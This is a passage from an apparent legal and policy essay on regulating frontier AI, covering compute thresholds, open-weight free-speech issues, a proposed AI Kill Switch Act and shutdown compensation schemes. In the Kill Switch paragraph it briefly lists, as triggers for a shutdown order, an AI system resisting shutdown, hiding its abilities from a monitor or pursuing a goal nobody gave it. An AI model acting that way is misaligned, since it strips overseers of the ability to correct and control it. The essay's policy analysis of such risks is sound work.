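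A statute also has to say what it covers. California's vetoed SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research links that amount to danger, and that OpenAI's small o1-mini model, which probably fell below the threshold, soon outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding. They propose regulating companies that spend heavily on AI development, whatever their individual models are like. Their reasons concern policy, but the proposal also has a legal advantage, because a rule for all large developers does not single out one product or require a regulator to defend a technical threshold that the next model makes obsolete.

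No statute can remove the free-speech problem with regulating open weights, which anyone can download. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That advice seems sensible because the main protections are deadlines and quick access to a judge, which a fair scheme would include anyway.

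Some proposals go much further than licensing. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban may create less exposure to compensation claims than a short halt to a popular product, because no company sells superintelligence yet and so none would lose an existing business. The claims would grow as companies invested in building it.

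The most detailed attempt to create an emergency power is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July. It would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident". Such incidents include at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage from behaviour the developer did not intend, as well as cases where a system resists being shut down, hides its abilities from a monitor, or pursues a goal nobody gave it. Incidents during structured testing would not count.

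A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the company could challenge it in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. This is much better than an export-control letter, because the company gets a stated ground, a quick answer and a way to go to court. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) still finds such proposals unclear about who decides, what stops, and when a shutdown is justified.

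The bill has other gaps. It gives customers no right of review, so a company like Legion would depend on the developer to sue. It sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order. Its largest penalty is $20 million a day, so the hypothetical developer above, which earns $50 million a day, could pay it and still come out ahead, at least until a judge ordered it to comply.

The easiest improvement would be an end date. Suppose each order lapsed after 30 days unless the Secretary published new findings. In the invented example, an order that wasn't renewed would cause a loss of $1.5 billion, and the expected award at 5 percent odds would be $75 million. But renewal could become automatic. The American emergency over Iran was still in force after more than 40 years, and the eviction ban was extended several times. Congress could guard against this by requiring stronger evidence for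 each renewal.

Hearings are a small burden, since in an emergency they can follow the order, and they would have changed several outcomes. Governments lost to Kadi, Bank Mellat and Ralls because they had not let the other side respond. When the evidence is secret, a court can hear both sides without publishing it, as Denmark does with special advocates. Hearings do slow officials down, but the June order ended only through talks, so officials had to hear the other side anyway.

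Built-in compensation is harder to get right. Musser recommends it because it makes a court less likely to strike down the restriction. But full compensation for the hypothetical 18-day halt would cost $900 million, 20 times the expected award, and the certainty of paying that much might deter officials far more than a small risk of a lawsuit. Full compensation would also pay companies for releasing dangerous products.

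One possible compromise comes from farm policy. When bird flu breaks out, the US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for the flocks it orders them to destroy, partly so that they report sick birds early. Large farms must have a biosecurity plan to qualify. AI regulators similarly depend on reports of weaknesses from developers and outside researchers, and a developer whose report could trigger an uncompensated shutdown has a reason to keep quiet. A government could cover part of a company's shutdown losses if the company reported the problem promptly and had followed its safety plan. If the government paid only when the model turned out to be safe, the regulator would have a reason to find the model dangerous, so someone else should make that decision. A levy on large developers could fund the payments.
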